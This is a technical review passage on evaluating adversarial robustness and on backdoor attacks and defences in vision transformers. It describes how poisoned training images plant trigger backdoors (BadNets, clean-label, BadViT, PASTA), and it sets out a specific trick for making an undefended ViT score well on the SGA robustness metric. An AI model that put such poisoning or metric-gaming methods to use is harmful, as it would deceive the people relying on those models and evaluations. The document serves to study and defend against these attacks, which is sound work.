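A tester could draw the curve by running AutoAttack at many budgets, but a minimum-norm attack does it in a single run. For each image it looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, and the model counts as robust on that image at any smaller budget. Suppose such an attack finds these distances, in grey levels, for two models on five images:

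| | Distances | Robust accuracy at 2 | At 4 | At 8 | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 1, 5, 5, 14 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 5.0 |
| Model B | 3, 3, 3, 6, 7 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 4.4 |

A distance of 0 means that the model misclassified the unaltered image. Model B is better at 2, but model A is better at 4 and 8, so their curves cross. A measured curve, like a single measured robust accuracy, is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

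The quality of the curve depends on how good the attack is, which AttackBench (2025) measures. It runs many minimum-norm attacks on the same model and keeps the smallest distance any of them found for each image. These distances give the lowest curve the attacks can produce together. An attack scores 100% if its own curve matches the lowest one, and its score falls the further its curve lies above that one.

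Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build on this to choose combinations of attacks. They count each forward or backward pass as one query. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the computation that improves the average score most per query. They built combinations that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, choosing them on 17 models and testing them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model.

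At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger. The largest combination matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 new models, and left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. This is weak evidence against overfitting to AutoAttack, since both methods depend heavily on APGD and could miss the same weaknesses. Under the ℓ2 norm, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models and left accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. For an ImageNet model by Rodriguez-Munoz et al., accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination. AutoAttack can therefore overestimate ℓ2 robust accuracy by several points for models trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

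To rank models without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). It is the area under a model's curve divided by the area for an imaginary model that combines the best result on each image from all the models tested. The table gives six of their ten ImageNet models, including three by Singh and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues:

| Model | AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255 | DOI, ℓ∞ | DOI, ℓ2 |
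|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez-Munoz et al. | 53.9 | 75.0 | 66.7 |
| Singh, first model | 53.8 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Singh, second model | 53.0 | 82.0 | 80.6 |
| Singh, third model | 51.3 | 79.5 | 86.3 |
| Debenedetti | 46.0 | 65.9 | 78.2 |
| Chen | 45.2 | 74.1 | 41.2 |

The Rodriguez-Munoz model leads at 4/255 by one image in 1,000 but comes fourth over the whole ℓ∞ curve. The Debenedetti and Chen models are almost level at 4/255, but Chen's is well ahead over the ℓ∞ curve and Debenedetti's transformer is far ahead under ℓ2, although both were adversarially trained with ℓ∞ attacks. Most of these differences would be missing from a table that reported only one of these measures.

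But the DOI still depends on a choice of budget. The area under a robustness curve equals the mean distance, as in the last column of the five-image example. An image that survives up to 14 grey levels therefore contributes as much as seven images that survive up to 2, even if no attacker would use 14. The imaginary best model doesn't affect the order, because every model's area is divided by the same number. So ranking by DOI is the same as ranking by mean distance, which gives a lot of weight to images that were already hard to attack.

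Scionis and colleagues also report how far ranks move as the budget changes. Under ℓ2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of this movement must be noise, because when the budget is so large that few images are still classified correctly, a handful of images can determine the order. At tiny budgets, the order mostly follows clean accuracy. Curves with margins of error would be more informative than counts of rank changes.

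The combinations can also rule out weak models with fewer queries. Extra queries can only lower a curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, the new model's curve will stay below. This works only for models with usable gradients, since the collection has no black-box attacks.

### Does the path of the attack add anything?

Unlike a curve, which shows only how far an attack must go, a trajectory shows what happens at each step. For each of his three Fashion-MNIST networks, Durgule ran PGD once on each of 3,000 correctly classified images and logged the loss, the angle between successive gradients and the step at which the prediction first became wrong.

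The average loss rose in nearly the same way for both adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 for one and 0.440 for the other. Durgule contrasts this small difference with their robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, and concludes that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness. However, he recorded the loss curves at a budget of 0.1, and the large accuracy gap appears only at 0.2. At 0.1, the networks score 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar loss curves. The result is therefore stronger evidence for testing at several budgets than for disregarding the loss.

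His gradient measurements support his conclusion better. A cosine similarity of 1 between successive gradients means that the attack keeps moving in the same direction. At the first step, the similarity averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 was slightly more robust even at the smaller budget, so steady gradients evidently don't imply a robust model.

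Durgule found that the step of first failure separated the networks most clearly. This is partly by construction, because the images that never fail in 20 steps are the ones that count towards robust accuracy in that run. The number of steps to failure also depends on the step size, so a minimum-norm distance is easier to compare between studies. Trajectories are still useful for finding out why an attack failed, for example when the loss stops rising after two steps.

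### A ranking from one gradient

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, try to rank models without attacking them. Their score, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), is based on the observation that robust models' gradients tend to follow the shapes in a picture, while ordinary models' gradients look more like noise.

For each image, SGA computes the gradient of the loss once, using the model's own prediction if the image has no label. It then reduces the gradient to its sign (+1, −1 or 0) at each colour value, smooths the result, and marks the edges where it changes most sharply. It finds edges in the image's brightness in the same way and compares the two edge maps. One of its comparison measures is the Dice similarity, which is twice the number of shared edge pixels divided by the total number of edge pixels in the two maps. If the image has 100 edge pixels,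 the gradient has 80 and they share 45, the similarity is 90/180 = 0.5. The model's score is the average over about ten images.

Wang and colleagues tested 38 models in four groups: image classifiers attacked under ℓ2, image classifiers attacked under ℓ∞, models that match images to text, and versions of LLaVA with different image encoders. The images were celebrity portraits or photographs of places, unrelated to the models' test sets. Pairwise agreement is the share of model pairs that SGA and 50-step PGD rank in the same order, so guessing would give 50%.

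| How the settings were chosen | Information about robustness used | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| On other models, then fixed | The order of those other models | 83.48 |
| To spread the scores as widely as possible | None | 83.72 |
| On models in the same group | The order of all but one of them | 85.36 |
| To fit the correct order itself | The full order | 97.82 |

The last row is only an upper limit. SGA has 4,608 possible settings, and the five models in the LLaVA group can be ordered in only 120 ways, so some setting will often fit by luck. Knowing the order of all the other models in a group added less than two points, a small gain for so much information.

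SGA took 18 seconds to score all 14 classifiers in the ℓ∞ group, whereas AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours for 1,000 images on one large Swin. For a developer with hundreds of saved models, 84% agreement may be good enough to decide which to attack first.

The average agreement is weaker evidence that SGA measures robustness than it looks, because some of the pairs were easy to rank. Agreement was highest in the ℓ2 group, at about 96% to 97% with the settings that use no information about robustness. This group consists of three ResNets, each adversarially trained at four budgets, plus one ordinary ResNet. The PGD ranking follows the training budget exactly, so ranking the models by budget alone and breaking ties at random would get 92% of the 78 pairs right on average. Agreement was lower in the LLaVA group, at 76% with portraits and 70% with places.

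SGA also works less well on plain ViTs. The ℓ∞ group contains two, with AutoAttack accuracies of 54.66% and 48.08%. Even with the best settings for that pair, SGA ranked them correctly in only 78% of portrait batches and 80% of place batches. It ranked the three ConvNeXts and the three Swins correctly every time. Wang and colleagues found that the gradients of ViTs and XCiTs were fragmented along patch boundaries, which breaks up the edges that SGA is meant to detect. Comparing a ViT with a CNN by SGA could therefore reflect the patch grid as much as robustness.

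SGA also cannot settle disagreements between attacks, because the attack it agrees with depends on its settings. PGD at 8/255 and AutoAttack at 4/255 ranked three of the 91 pairs in the ℓ∞ group differently. Two of those pairs involved a WideResNet-50-2, which ranked above XCiT-S12 and the Swin-B of Mo and colleagues under PGD but below both under AutoAttack. With portraits and no information about robustness, SGA matched the AutoAttack order in 99% of the tests of the disputed pairs. With settings fitted to the PGD order, it matched the PGD order in 85%.

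Disagreement between a score and an attack is also hard to interpret. Of the seven models that match images to text, one ViT-L ranked first under PGD but usually fifth under SGA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two methods may capture different properties, but SGA could also be wrong, or PGD could have been too weak against this model. Only a stronger attack could settle the question, because a successful attack produces an image that the model gets wrong, and a low SGA score does not.

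A model could probably be built to score well without being robust. Wang and colleagues argue that anyone who wants a better score must change how the model responds to its input, and that earlier work links better-aligned gradients to real robustness. That may hold for ordinary training, but a deliberate trick needs no such training. Take an undefended ViT and round each input value to the nearest of the 256 levels that an image file already uses. Rounding leaves an ordinary photograph unchanged, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the ViT's own gradient disappears. Then add to one class's logit the term

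10⁻⁶ · ½ Σ (xᵢ − 0.5)²

where xᵢ runs over all the colour values, from 0 to 1. For a 224 × 224 image this changes the logit by less than 0.02, so predictions hardly ever change. Its gradient is proportional to xᵢ − 0.5, which has one sign for bright values and the other for dark ones. The only gradient left is now a black-and-white copy of the picture, with edges where the picture has them.

The settings that Wang and colleagues reused for their ℓ∞ groups keep the largest 90% of gradient entries regardless of their absolute size, so the factor of 10⁻⁶ would not reveal the trick. An attacker who used BPDA to bypass the rounding would break this model as easily as the original ViT.

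## How a backdoor gets into a vision transformer

Robust accuracy doesn't cover backdoors, which an attacker has usually planted before the tester receives the model.

### From an altered picture to a triggered prediction

Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg described BadNets, the simplest backdoor attack, in 2017. Suppose an attacker pastes the same small square into one corner of 2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, or 5%, and changes their labels to "cat". The victim then trains a model on the whole set. The altered images show trucks, frogs and ships, so only the square predicts their new label. The other 47,500 images keep their correct labels. The easiest way for the model to get a low loss on both groups is to learn to classify ordinary images correctly and to label any image with the square "cat". When the attacker later pastes the square onto a picture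 of a truck, the model classifies it as a cat.

Studies differ in how much control they give the attacker. The BadNets attacker trains the model for a client. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022), the attacker only supplies data and cannot change the architecture or the training settings. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes a dishonest model provider who controls everything and publishes the weights for others to download. The TrojViT attack changes a few bits of the stored weights. A high ASR from an attacker who controls the training doesn't show that someone who can only add images to a dataset would do as well.

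### Labels and triggers

BadNets is a dirty-label attack because the poisoned images have wrong labels. Anyone who looks through the data can spot a truck labelled "cat" with a square in the corner. In a clean-label attack, every label matches its image.

Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, tested a clean-label attack that hides the trigger. Each poisoned picture looks like an ordinary member of the target class, but small pixel changes make the network's features for it resemble those of a picture from another class with the trigger pasted on. The classifier learns to connect those features with the target label, so the trigger works at test time even though it never appears in the training data. A visual check of the training pictures and labels would therefore miss the attack.

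Triggers also differ in how they change the image:

| Type | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | One small region, in the same way every time | BadNets, TrojanNN |
| Blended | The whole image, through a faint fixed pattern | Blended |
| Image-dependent | A change that varies with the picture | WaNet (slight warping), BPP (coarser colours), SSBA, InputAware |

Attack categories are not consistent between papers. Doan and colleagues call WaNet a blended attack because it affects the whole image, while Karayalçin and colleagues class it as image-dependent, or dynamic. An average over "blended attacks" can therefore cover different attacks in different papers.

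### A trigger that fills one patch

On a ViT with 16-pixel patches, a 16 × 16 trigger can fill exactly one patch. If the trigger replaces the original pixels, that patch's token is identical in every triggered image before the model adds the position embedding. If the attacker moves the trigger half a patch down and half a patch across, it covers a quarter of each of four patches, and the rest of each patch varies between images. An aligned trigger therefore gives the attention layers one constant token, and training can teach the model to give that token most of the attention, as it does with an adversarial patch.

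Yuan and colleagues built BadViT (2023) around this effect by optimising a patch-filling trigger to attract attention. Liu and colleagues report that Yuan and colleagues found such triggers more effective against ViTs than blended ones. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) mentions that BadViT also has a version with an invisible trigger. When Liu and colleagues ran BadViT on four datasets, its ASR was at least 99.85% on each.

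A backdoor can work without capturing attention. Liu and colleagues' attack, PASTA, penalises differences between the attention maps of clean and triggered images during training, and it works nearly as well as BadViT. WaNet, which has no single patch to attend to, also succeeds on ViTs. So although an abnormal attention map can be evidence of a backdoor, a normal one doesn't rule it out.

### Moving the trigger at test time

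Most evaluations put the trigger in the same place at test time as in training. Liu and colleagues instead moved it across the image and averaged the ASR over all positions. They used the 196 patches for a ViT and all 900 possible positions of a 3 × 3 trigger for a small CNN on CIFAR-10. The ViT's trigger filled one patch and either replaced the pixels there or added a faint pattern to them.

| Model and dataset | Trigger during training | Average ASR over positions |
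|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3, top left or centre | About 10 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 3 × 3, top left | 5.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 9 × 9, top left | 7.52 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 16 × 16, faint, centre | 79.76 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 16 × 16, replacing the pixels, centre | 99.30 |

Moving the trigger by a few pixels made the attack fail in the CNNs. The small CNN's 10% may even mean that the trigger had no effect in other positions. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so if the tester includes pictures from the target class, an accurate model assigns about 10% of the pictures to that class even without a trigger.

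Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to self-attention, but the small CNN and the ViT they compared also differed in dataset, image size, trigger size and training. The ResNet-18 runs remove the difference in dataset, but their trigger was in a corner during training, while the high ViT figures come from triggers in the centre. Corner triggers were also weak on the ViT. A faint trigger placed in the top left corner during training worked well only in that row and column.

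Position embeddings may explain the pattern of rows and columns. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that patches in the same row or column of a trained ViT have similar position embeddings. Moving the trigger along its row would therefore change its token only slightly, and the later layers could still recognise it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, making a faint central trigger eight times stronger also raised its average ASR across positions from 67.01% to 98.89%.

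Their comparison of complete attacks shows that ViTs do not always tolerate a moved trigger:

| Attack on ViT-Base | CIFAR-10, trained position | CIFAR-10, all positions | ImageNet, trained position | ImageNet, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.67 | 14.54 | 99.93 | 1.17 |
| BadViT | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.85 | 99.83 |
| PASTA | 99.93 | 99.97 | 99.56 | 97.70 |

The plain BadNets patch depends on its position almost as much in a ViT as in a CNN. Its placement during training is a likely reason. Liu and colleagues adapted BadNets to ViTs following Doan and colleagues, whose example has the square in the bottom right corner. So a ViT can respond to a trigger far from its trained position, but whether it does depends on where the trigger was in training, how strong it is and how the attacker trained the model.

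PASTA varies the trigger's position during training and keeps the trigger faint. Its ASR over all positions averaged 99.13% across four datasets, but BadViT had already done slightly better with a more visible trigger. PASTA's advance is therefore the combination of a faint trigger with freedom of position. It also reduces clean accuracy, by more than Liu and colleagues state. They give the largest loss as 2.96 points, but their ImageNet figures show a fall from 77.34% to 73.38%, or 3.96 points.

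An ASR measured with the trigger at one position applies only to that position. A defence that blocks the trigger at the position used in training may leave it effective everywhere else, so the test should include other positions and, if the attacker could use them, several copies at once.

### Are ViTs easier to poison than CNNs?

Doan and colleagues compared ViTs and CNNs under dirty-label attacks. They started from models with ImageNet-21K pre-training, altered less than 10% of the images in each dataset, and fine-tuned every model on the result. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs. BiT is a large pre-trained ResNet. The table gives ASR for BadNets:

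| Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.47 | 97.82 | 96.95 | 97.17 | 97.09 |
| GTSRB | 96.46 | 95.62 | 91.21 | 94.33 | 94.77 |
| TinyImageNet | 98.02 | 95.77 | 88.57 | 96.16 | 96.94 |

They conclude that ViTs are at least as vulnerable as CNNs, and perhaps slightly more so to patch triggers. The plain ViT has the highest ASR on every dataset, but on TinyImageNet DeiT is below both ResNet18 and BiT. With WaNet, every model has an ASR above 98% on every dataset. When nearly every attack succeeds, the test can't show which model is easier to poison. A better comparison would reduce the number of poisoned images until some of the attacks fail.

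Subramanya and colleagues tested a clean-label attack by adding 600 poisoned pictures to ImageNet, or 0.05% of the training set, and training only the last layer of each network. For each of ten pairs of classes, such as mountain bike and iPod, they pasted a 30 × 30 trigger onto test pictures of the first class and counted how often the model chose the second.

| Model | Type | Clean accuracy before poisoning | Clean accuracy after poisoning | Average ASR |
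|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CNN | 71.58 | 71.59 | 55.0 |
| ResNet18 | CNN | 66.68 | 66.67 | 41.8 |
| ResNet50 | CNN | 73.94 | 73.94 | 34.8 |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 79.09 | 79.04 | 61.4 |
| PatchConv | CNN layers with attention at the end | 80.00 | 80.26 | 38.4 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 85.30 | 85.30 | 83.9 |

ViT-Base and CaiT were the easiest to poison, but PatchConv, which Subramanya and colleagues count as a transformer, was harder to poison than VGG16 and ResNet18. ASR also varied between class pairs, from 32% to 84% for ViT-Base and from 6% to 60% for ResNet50. These two models were tested on the same ten pairs, and ViT-Base had the higher ASR on nine and tied on the tenth, so the choice of classes probably doesn't explain the gap between them. PatchConv had a higher ASR than ResNet50 on five of the ten, which doesn't suggest a difference between the two.

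Even the clear gap between ViT-Base and ResNet50 may not reflect how readily attention learns a trigger. The earlier layers stayed frozen, so the experiment tests whether a new last layer can learn to detect the trigger from existing features. Making the poisoned images also requires small pixel changes that greatly alter those features, much as in an adversarial example. A network whose features are easy to alter would therefore be easier to poison by this method, whatever its architecture.

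Clean accuracy hardly changed in any of these models. Together, the two studies show that ViTs have no built-in protection against poisoning, but not that ViTs as a class are easier to poison than CNNs.

### One direction for the trigger

A researcher who knows a backdoor's trigger can look for the backdoor inside a ViT. Karayalçin and colleagues did this with ready-made ViT-Base models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks. The models covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, seven attacks, and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

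For each of n pictures, they ran a clean copy and a triggered copy through the model, recorded the activations x and x_t at a given layer, and averaged the differences:

r = (1/n) Σ (x_t − x)

Averaging the changes across pictures tends to cancel out whatever is particular to one picture, leaving what the trigger adds to all of them. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the trigger changes them by (2, 4) in one picture and (4, 4) in another. The average change is r = (3, 4). Karayalçin and colleagues computed one version of r from the [CLS] token alone and another from all tokens together.

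Karayalçin and colleagues used activation steering to test whether r causes the backdoor's behaviour or merely accompanies it. They added r to the activations of clean pictures, which should produce the attacker's label, and subtracted it from those of triggered pictures, which should restore the true label. For each model, they used the layer where these effects rose most sharply. With all tokens, adding r sent 93.7% of clean pictures to the target class, and subtracting it gave 53.8% of triggered pictures their true label. With [CLS] alone, the figures were 67.6% and 21.3%. They did not tune the strength of the steering, so these may not be the largest possible effects.

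They then removed the direction from the weights. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1, and let W be any weight matrix whose output goes into that stream. The new matrix is

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

In the example, r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). If the original W produces (5, 5), the part along r̂ has length 0.6 · 5 + 0.8 · 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 · (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. Karayalçin and colleagues changed the patch embedding and the output matrices of every attention module and small network in this way, so none of them could add anything in the trigger's direction.

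| Dataset | Models | ASR before | ASR after | Recovered accuracy after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 84.6 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 51.4 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.0 | 1.3 | 56.4 | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 | 6.7 | 64.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 |

These averages leave out models whose initial ASR was below 90%. Excluding them doesn't seem to inflate the results, because removal also worked on weaker backdoors. It reduced the ASR of a BadNets model on CIFAR-100 from 78.7% to zero. The only real failure was the Blended attack on CIFAR-100, where one model's ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. The ASR of every other attack fell below 5%.

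Clean accuracy fell only slightly, but recognition of the target class seems to have fallen much more. The appendix also lists recall, the share of a class's clean pictures that the model recognises, apparently for the target class. On CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5%, removal cut recall from 75% to 14% for WaNet, from 73% to 38% for BPP and from 90% to zero for TrojanNN. The class supplies only 100 of the 10,000 test pictures, so losing it entirely lowers clean accuracy by less than one point.

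A likely cause is that r mixes two features. In the later layers, a triggered picture differs from its clean copy both because it contains the trigger and because the model has begun to treat it as a member of the target class. Removing r may damage both features. A model that never chooses the target class has an ASR of zero by definition, so ASR alone would overstate the repair. Recovered accuracy shows that part of the repair is real. For TrojanNN it rose from 0.3% to 55.7%, so the model again recognised over half of the triggered pictures. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the remaining gap to the trigger distorting the picture.

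All of this requires knowing the trigger, because r comes from pairs of pictures with and without it. Defenders who only have a model they suspect has a backdoor lack such pairs and would have to reconstruct the trigger first. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore present the removal as a test of how backdoors work, and its 6.7% ASR should not be ranked against the results of defences that start without knowing the trigger.

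### Where the model picks up the trigger

Steering at each layer in turn shows how information about the trigger moves through the model. For static triggers such as BadNets, TrojanNN and Blended, adding the all-token version of r works from the earliest layers, because the trigger looks the same in every picture and r nearly reproduces its effect on each patch. Image-dependent triggers vary too much for one fixed vector to reproduce their effect in the early layers, so steering reaches full strength only in later layers.

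The [CLS] version of r has almost no effect in the early layers, but its effect then rises sharply over two or three layers. This suggests that attention has by then carried the trigger's information to the token used for classification. The rise comes earlier for WaNet, SSBA and BPP than for static triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can detect traces of these faint triggers in each token separately, but has to recognise particular content at particular positions to detect static ones. In Blended, for example, a picture of Hello Kitty covers the whole image, so each patch contains a different piece of it.

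The pattern was similar across datasets and poisoning rates. For SSBA, the rise began around the fifth or sixth layer each time. DeiT-S and Swin-S models with BadNets and WaNet backdoors also behaved much like ViT-Base. Swin has no [CLS] token, so the researchers averaged over all its tokens instead. The layer where a trigger takes effect seems to depend more on the kind of trigger than on the dataset.

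### What PGD does to a backdoored model

A trigger and an adversarial perturbation both push an image towards a wrong class, so an ordinary attack might find the backdoor. Earlier studies of CNNs reported that PGD tends to move clean images into the backdoor's target class and often returns triggered images to their true class. Karayalçin and colleagues tested both findings on ViTs with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

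When PGD started from clean pictures, the share it moved to the target class depended on the trigger. On CIFAR-100 with a 10% poisoning rate, PGD moved about 41% of pictures to the target class in the BPP model, 4.1% in the WaNet model and 0.7% in the TrojanNN model. An even spread over the 100 classes would put about 1% in the target class. On TinyImageNet, PGD moved about 70% to the target class in the SSBA model.

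PGD seems to have used the backdoor when it reached the target class in the BPP and WaNet models. Karayalçin and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between r and the change that PGD made to the [CLS] activations. In a middle layer, it averaged 0.84 for BPP and 0.72 for WaNet on pictures that ended in the target class, and 0.21 and −0.18 on the others. For BadNets it was 0.08 in both groups. The difference between BadNets and the other two makes sense because PGD, limited to changes of eight grey levels, can imitate a faint trigger but not a bright square.

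A tester can't reliably detect a backdoor by counting how many pictures PGD moves into each class. This method works best for faint triggers and for datasets with few classes. With BadNets on CIFAR-100, other classes received as many pictures as the target class did.

PGD restored the true class in roughly 20% to 50% of triggered pictures. In the later layers, its changes pointed strongly against r, often with a similarity below −0.5, even when the picture ended in another wrong class. Karayalçin and colleagues take this as evidence that PGD must first undo the backdoor, which would explain why earlier work found that triggered pictures need more steps. But if r also contains the target-class feature, any change that moves a picture out of the target class would point partly against r. The result in the later layers therefore can't show that PGD is reversing the trigger itself.

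Karayalçin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Min and colleagues in which adversarial examples could reactivate backdoors in models that had been purified to remove them. A backdoor may therefore still be present, but harder to activate, when the original trigger has a low attack success rate (ASR).

### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. A ViT's final classifier has one row of weights for each class, and a class's score is high when the final [CLS] vector points in the direction of its row. If an early layer writes strongly in the direction of one class's row, the model may have a shortcut to that class.

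The detector multiplies each class's row by the output weights of the first few layers and counts how many results exceed a threshold in size. It then subtracts the second-highest class count from the highest and divides the difference by the spread of the counts for all classes except the top one. A ratio above 3 marks the top class as suspicious. The check takes about a minute per model.

The detection method found WaNet and BPP easily, was borderline on SSBA, and failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. This fits the layer results, because the faint triggers reach [CLS] earlier. Karayalçin and colleagues show results over many thresholds and numbers of layers, but a defender would have to choose a threshold and a number of layers in advance and know how often the method wrongly flags clean models. They also acknowledge that an attacker who controls the training could adapt the backdoor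 to avoid detection.

### Adversarial training and backdoors

Weng and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks trained to resist adversarial examples became more vulnerable to backdoor attacks, and Karayalçin and colleagues cite this as a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. One plausible reason is that adversarial training discourages a model from using faint clues. A trigger such as a bright square remains visible after any change within the perturbation budget, so it becomes one of the more dependable clues in the training set. By the same reasoning, adversarial training could make a very faint trigger harder to plant.

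Neither possibility is established for ViTs. Karayalçin and colleagues say that earlier work linking adversarial examples and backdoors covered only CNNs, and they ran PGD on backdoored ViTs without training any of them adversarially. A direct test would be to train the same ViT on the same poisoned pictures with and without PGD, at several poisoning rates and with both patch and faint triggers, and compare the ASR.

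## Backdoor defences built for vision transformers

Defences that work well on backdoored CNNs are much less effective on ViTs, as Karayalçin and colleagues note. Researchers have therefore tried using features specific to ViTs, such as patches and attention maps, to find a trigger in an image or to stop a backdoor from forming. These defences work only if the trigger behaves as their designers expect, so their measured effectiveness depends heavily on which triggers the designers tested and whether the attacker knew the defence.

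### Dropping and shuffling patches

The patch-processing defence by Doan and colleagues disturbs the same image many times and counts how often the model's prediction changes. PatchDrop removes randomly chosen patches, and PatchShuffle randomly rearranges all the patches. Both act before the model adds position embeddings, so a shuffled patch gets the embedding of its new position and the model receives a jumbled image. Shuffling the tokens after the embeddings are added would not change a ViT's prediction, because attention treats tokens as an unordered set.

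PatchDrop separates clean images from images with a patch trigger. A ViT uses evidence from the whole image, and on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB its clean accuracy fell only slightly when PatchDrop removed almost half of the image. A BadNets trigger is a square in one place, so removing that part of the image disables the backdoor and changes the prediction. If PatchDrop removes 6 of the 64 patches in an 8 × 8 grid and the trigger fits inside a single patch, each trial has a 9.4% chance of removing the trigger, and 40 trials have a 98% chance of removing it at least once.

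Blended triggers need the opposite test, which flags images whose prediction changes too rarely when their patches are shuffled. These triggers leave part of their pattern in every patch, and Doan and colleagues found that the backdoor usually still works after shuffling. Shuffling disrupts the objects in clean images much more, so the model's predictions for those images change more often.

To set the thresholds, the defender takes a few hundred clean images and counts the changes in prediction for each one. The PatchDrop threshold is the 90th percentile of these counts, and the PatchShuffle threshold is the 10th. The defence rejects a new image if its prediction changes more often than the PatchDrop threshold or less often than the PatchShuffle threshold. The defender doesn't need to know what kind of trigger the attacker used.

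The table gives the percentage of triggered images that the defence caught and the percentage of clean images that it wrongly rejected. ReFool is a blended attack whose trigger looks like a faint reflection in glass.

| Dataset | Model | BadNets caught | Clean rejected | ReFool caught | Clean rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 90.1 | 0.5 | 90.0 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeiT | 91.9 | 3.8 | 66.8 | 18.5 |
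| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 88.8 | 10.7 | 48.9 | 10.7 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 94.9 | 1.2 | 84.1 | 4.4 |
| GTSRB | DeiT | 93.6 | 2.3 | 83.6 | 6.4 |
| GTSRB | ResNet18 | 93.8 | 10.0 | 80.2 | 3.4 |
| TinyImageNet | ViT | 95.8 | 35.3 | 90.9 | 12.3 |
| TinyImageNet | DeiT | 95.8 | 35.3 | 85.3 | 15.0 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet18 | 99.0 | 43.5 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

Under BadNets, the defence wrongly rejects less than 3% of clean images for the plain ViT on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but 35% on TinyImageNet. The TinyImageNet result contradicts Doan and colleagues' statement that the rate on ViTs is below 3%. At a 35% rate, if one image in 1,000 carried a trigger, the defender would reject about 350 clean images along with it. The percentile rule should have limited the rate to about 20%, because each of the two thresholds can reject at most about 10% of clean images if the calibration images resemble the test images. Either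 the calibration images did not resemble the test images, or the thresholds in this experiment differed from the described rule.

The same tests can clean a training set. The defender trains a model on the suspect data for 50 epochs, uses it to find and remove poisoned images, and trains again on the rest. With no clean images for calibration, the defender sets the PatchDrop threshold to zero, so a single changed prediction is enough to discard an image. After retraining, the ViT's ASR under a patch attack was 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on TinyImageNet, the rates to expect without a backdoor when the test includes target-class images. The ViT's clean accuracy stayed within about 1% of its original value, while BiT's fell by over 10% on TinyImageNet. False alarms do less harm in training-time filtering than in test-time filtering, at least for a pre-trained ViT, which can probably spare many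 of its fine-tuning images.

### Covering the most influential area

Subramanya and colleagues try to find the trigger and hide it. Their defence classifies the image, then computes a heatmap of the areas that led to the predicted class. For ViTs, the heatmap comes from GradRollout, which multiplies the attention weights by the gradients of that class's score and averages over the heads. The defence then puts a black square over the hottest point and classifies the image again. The defence roughly doubles the time per image, but it needs no clean images or retraining.

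The main assumption is that the defender knows the trigger's approximate size. In the main tests, the black square measured 30 × 30 pixels, the same size as the trigger. The models carried the clean-label backdoors with hidden triggers described in the previous section. Overlap is the area the square and the trigger share, divided by the total area they cover together, so 1 means a perfect match.

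| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.6 | 59.0 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 0.19 |
| ResNet18 | 66.7 | 55.4 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 0.07 |
| ResNet50 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 0.04 |
| ViT-Base | 79.0 | 76.9 | 61.4 | 16.4 | 0.47 |
| PatchConv | 80.3 | 76.0 | 38.4 | 14.4 | 0.27 |
| CaiT | 85.3 | 74.2 | 83.9 | 31.0 | 0.66 |

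The defence works on the transformers because their heatmaps highlight the trigger. On the CNNs, the square usually lands elsewhere, often presumably on the object, so clean accuracy falls by ten points or more and the backdoor still works. Two other heatmap methods did no better on ResNet18. If every image has the typical overlap of 0.47, the square covers about 64% of the trigger, so hiding part of a trigger is often enough to stop the backdoor.

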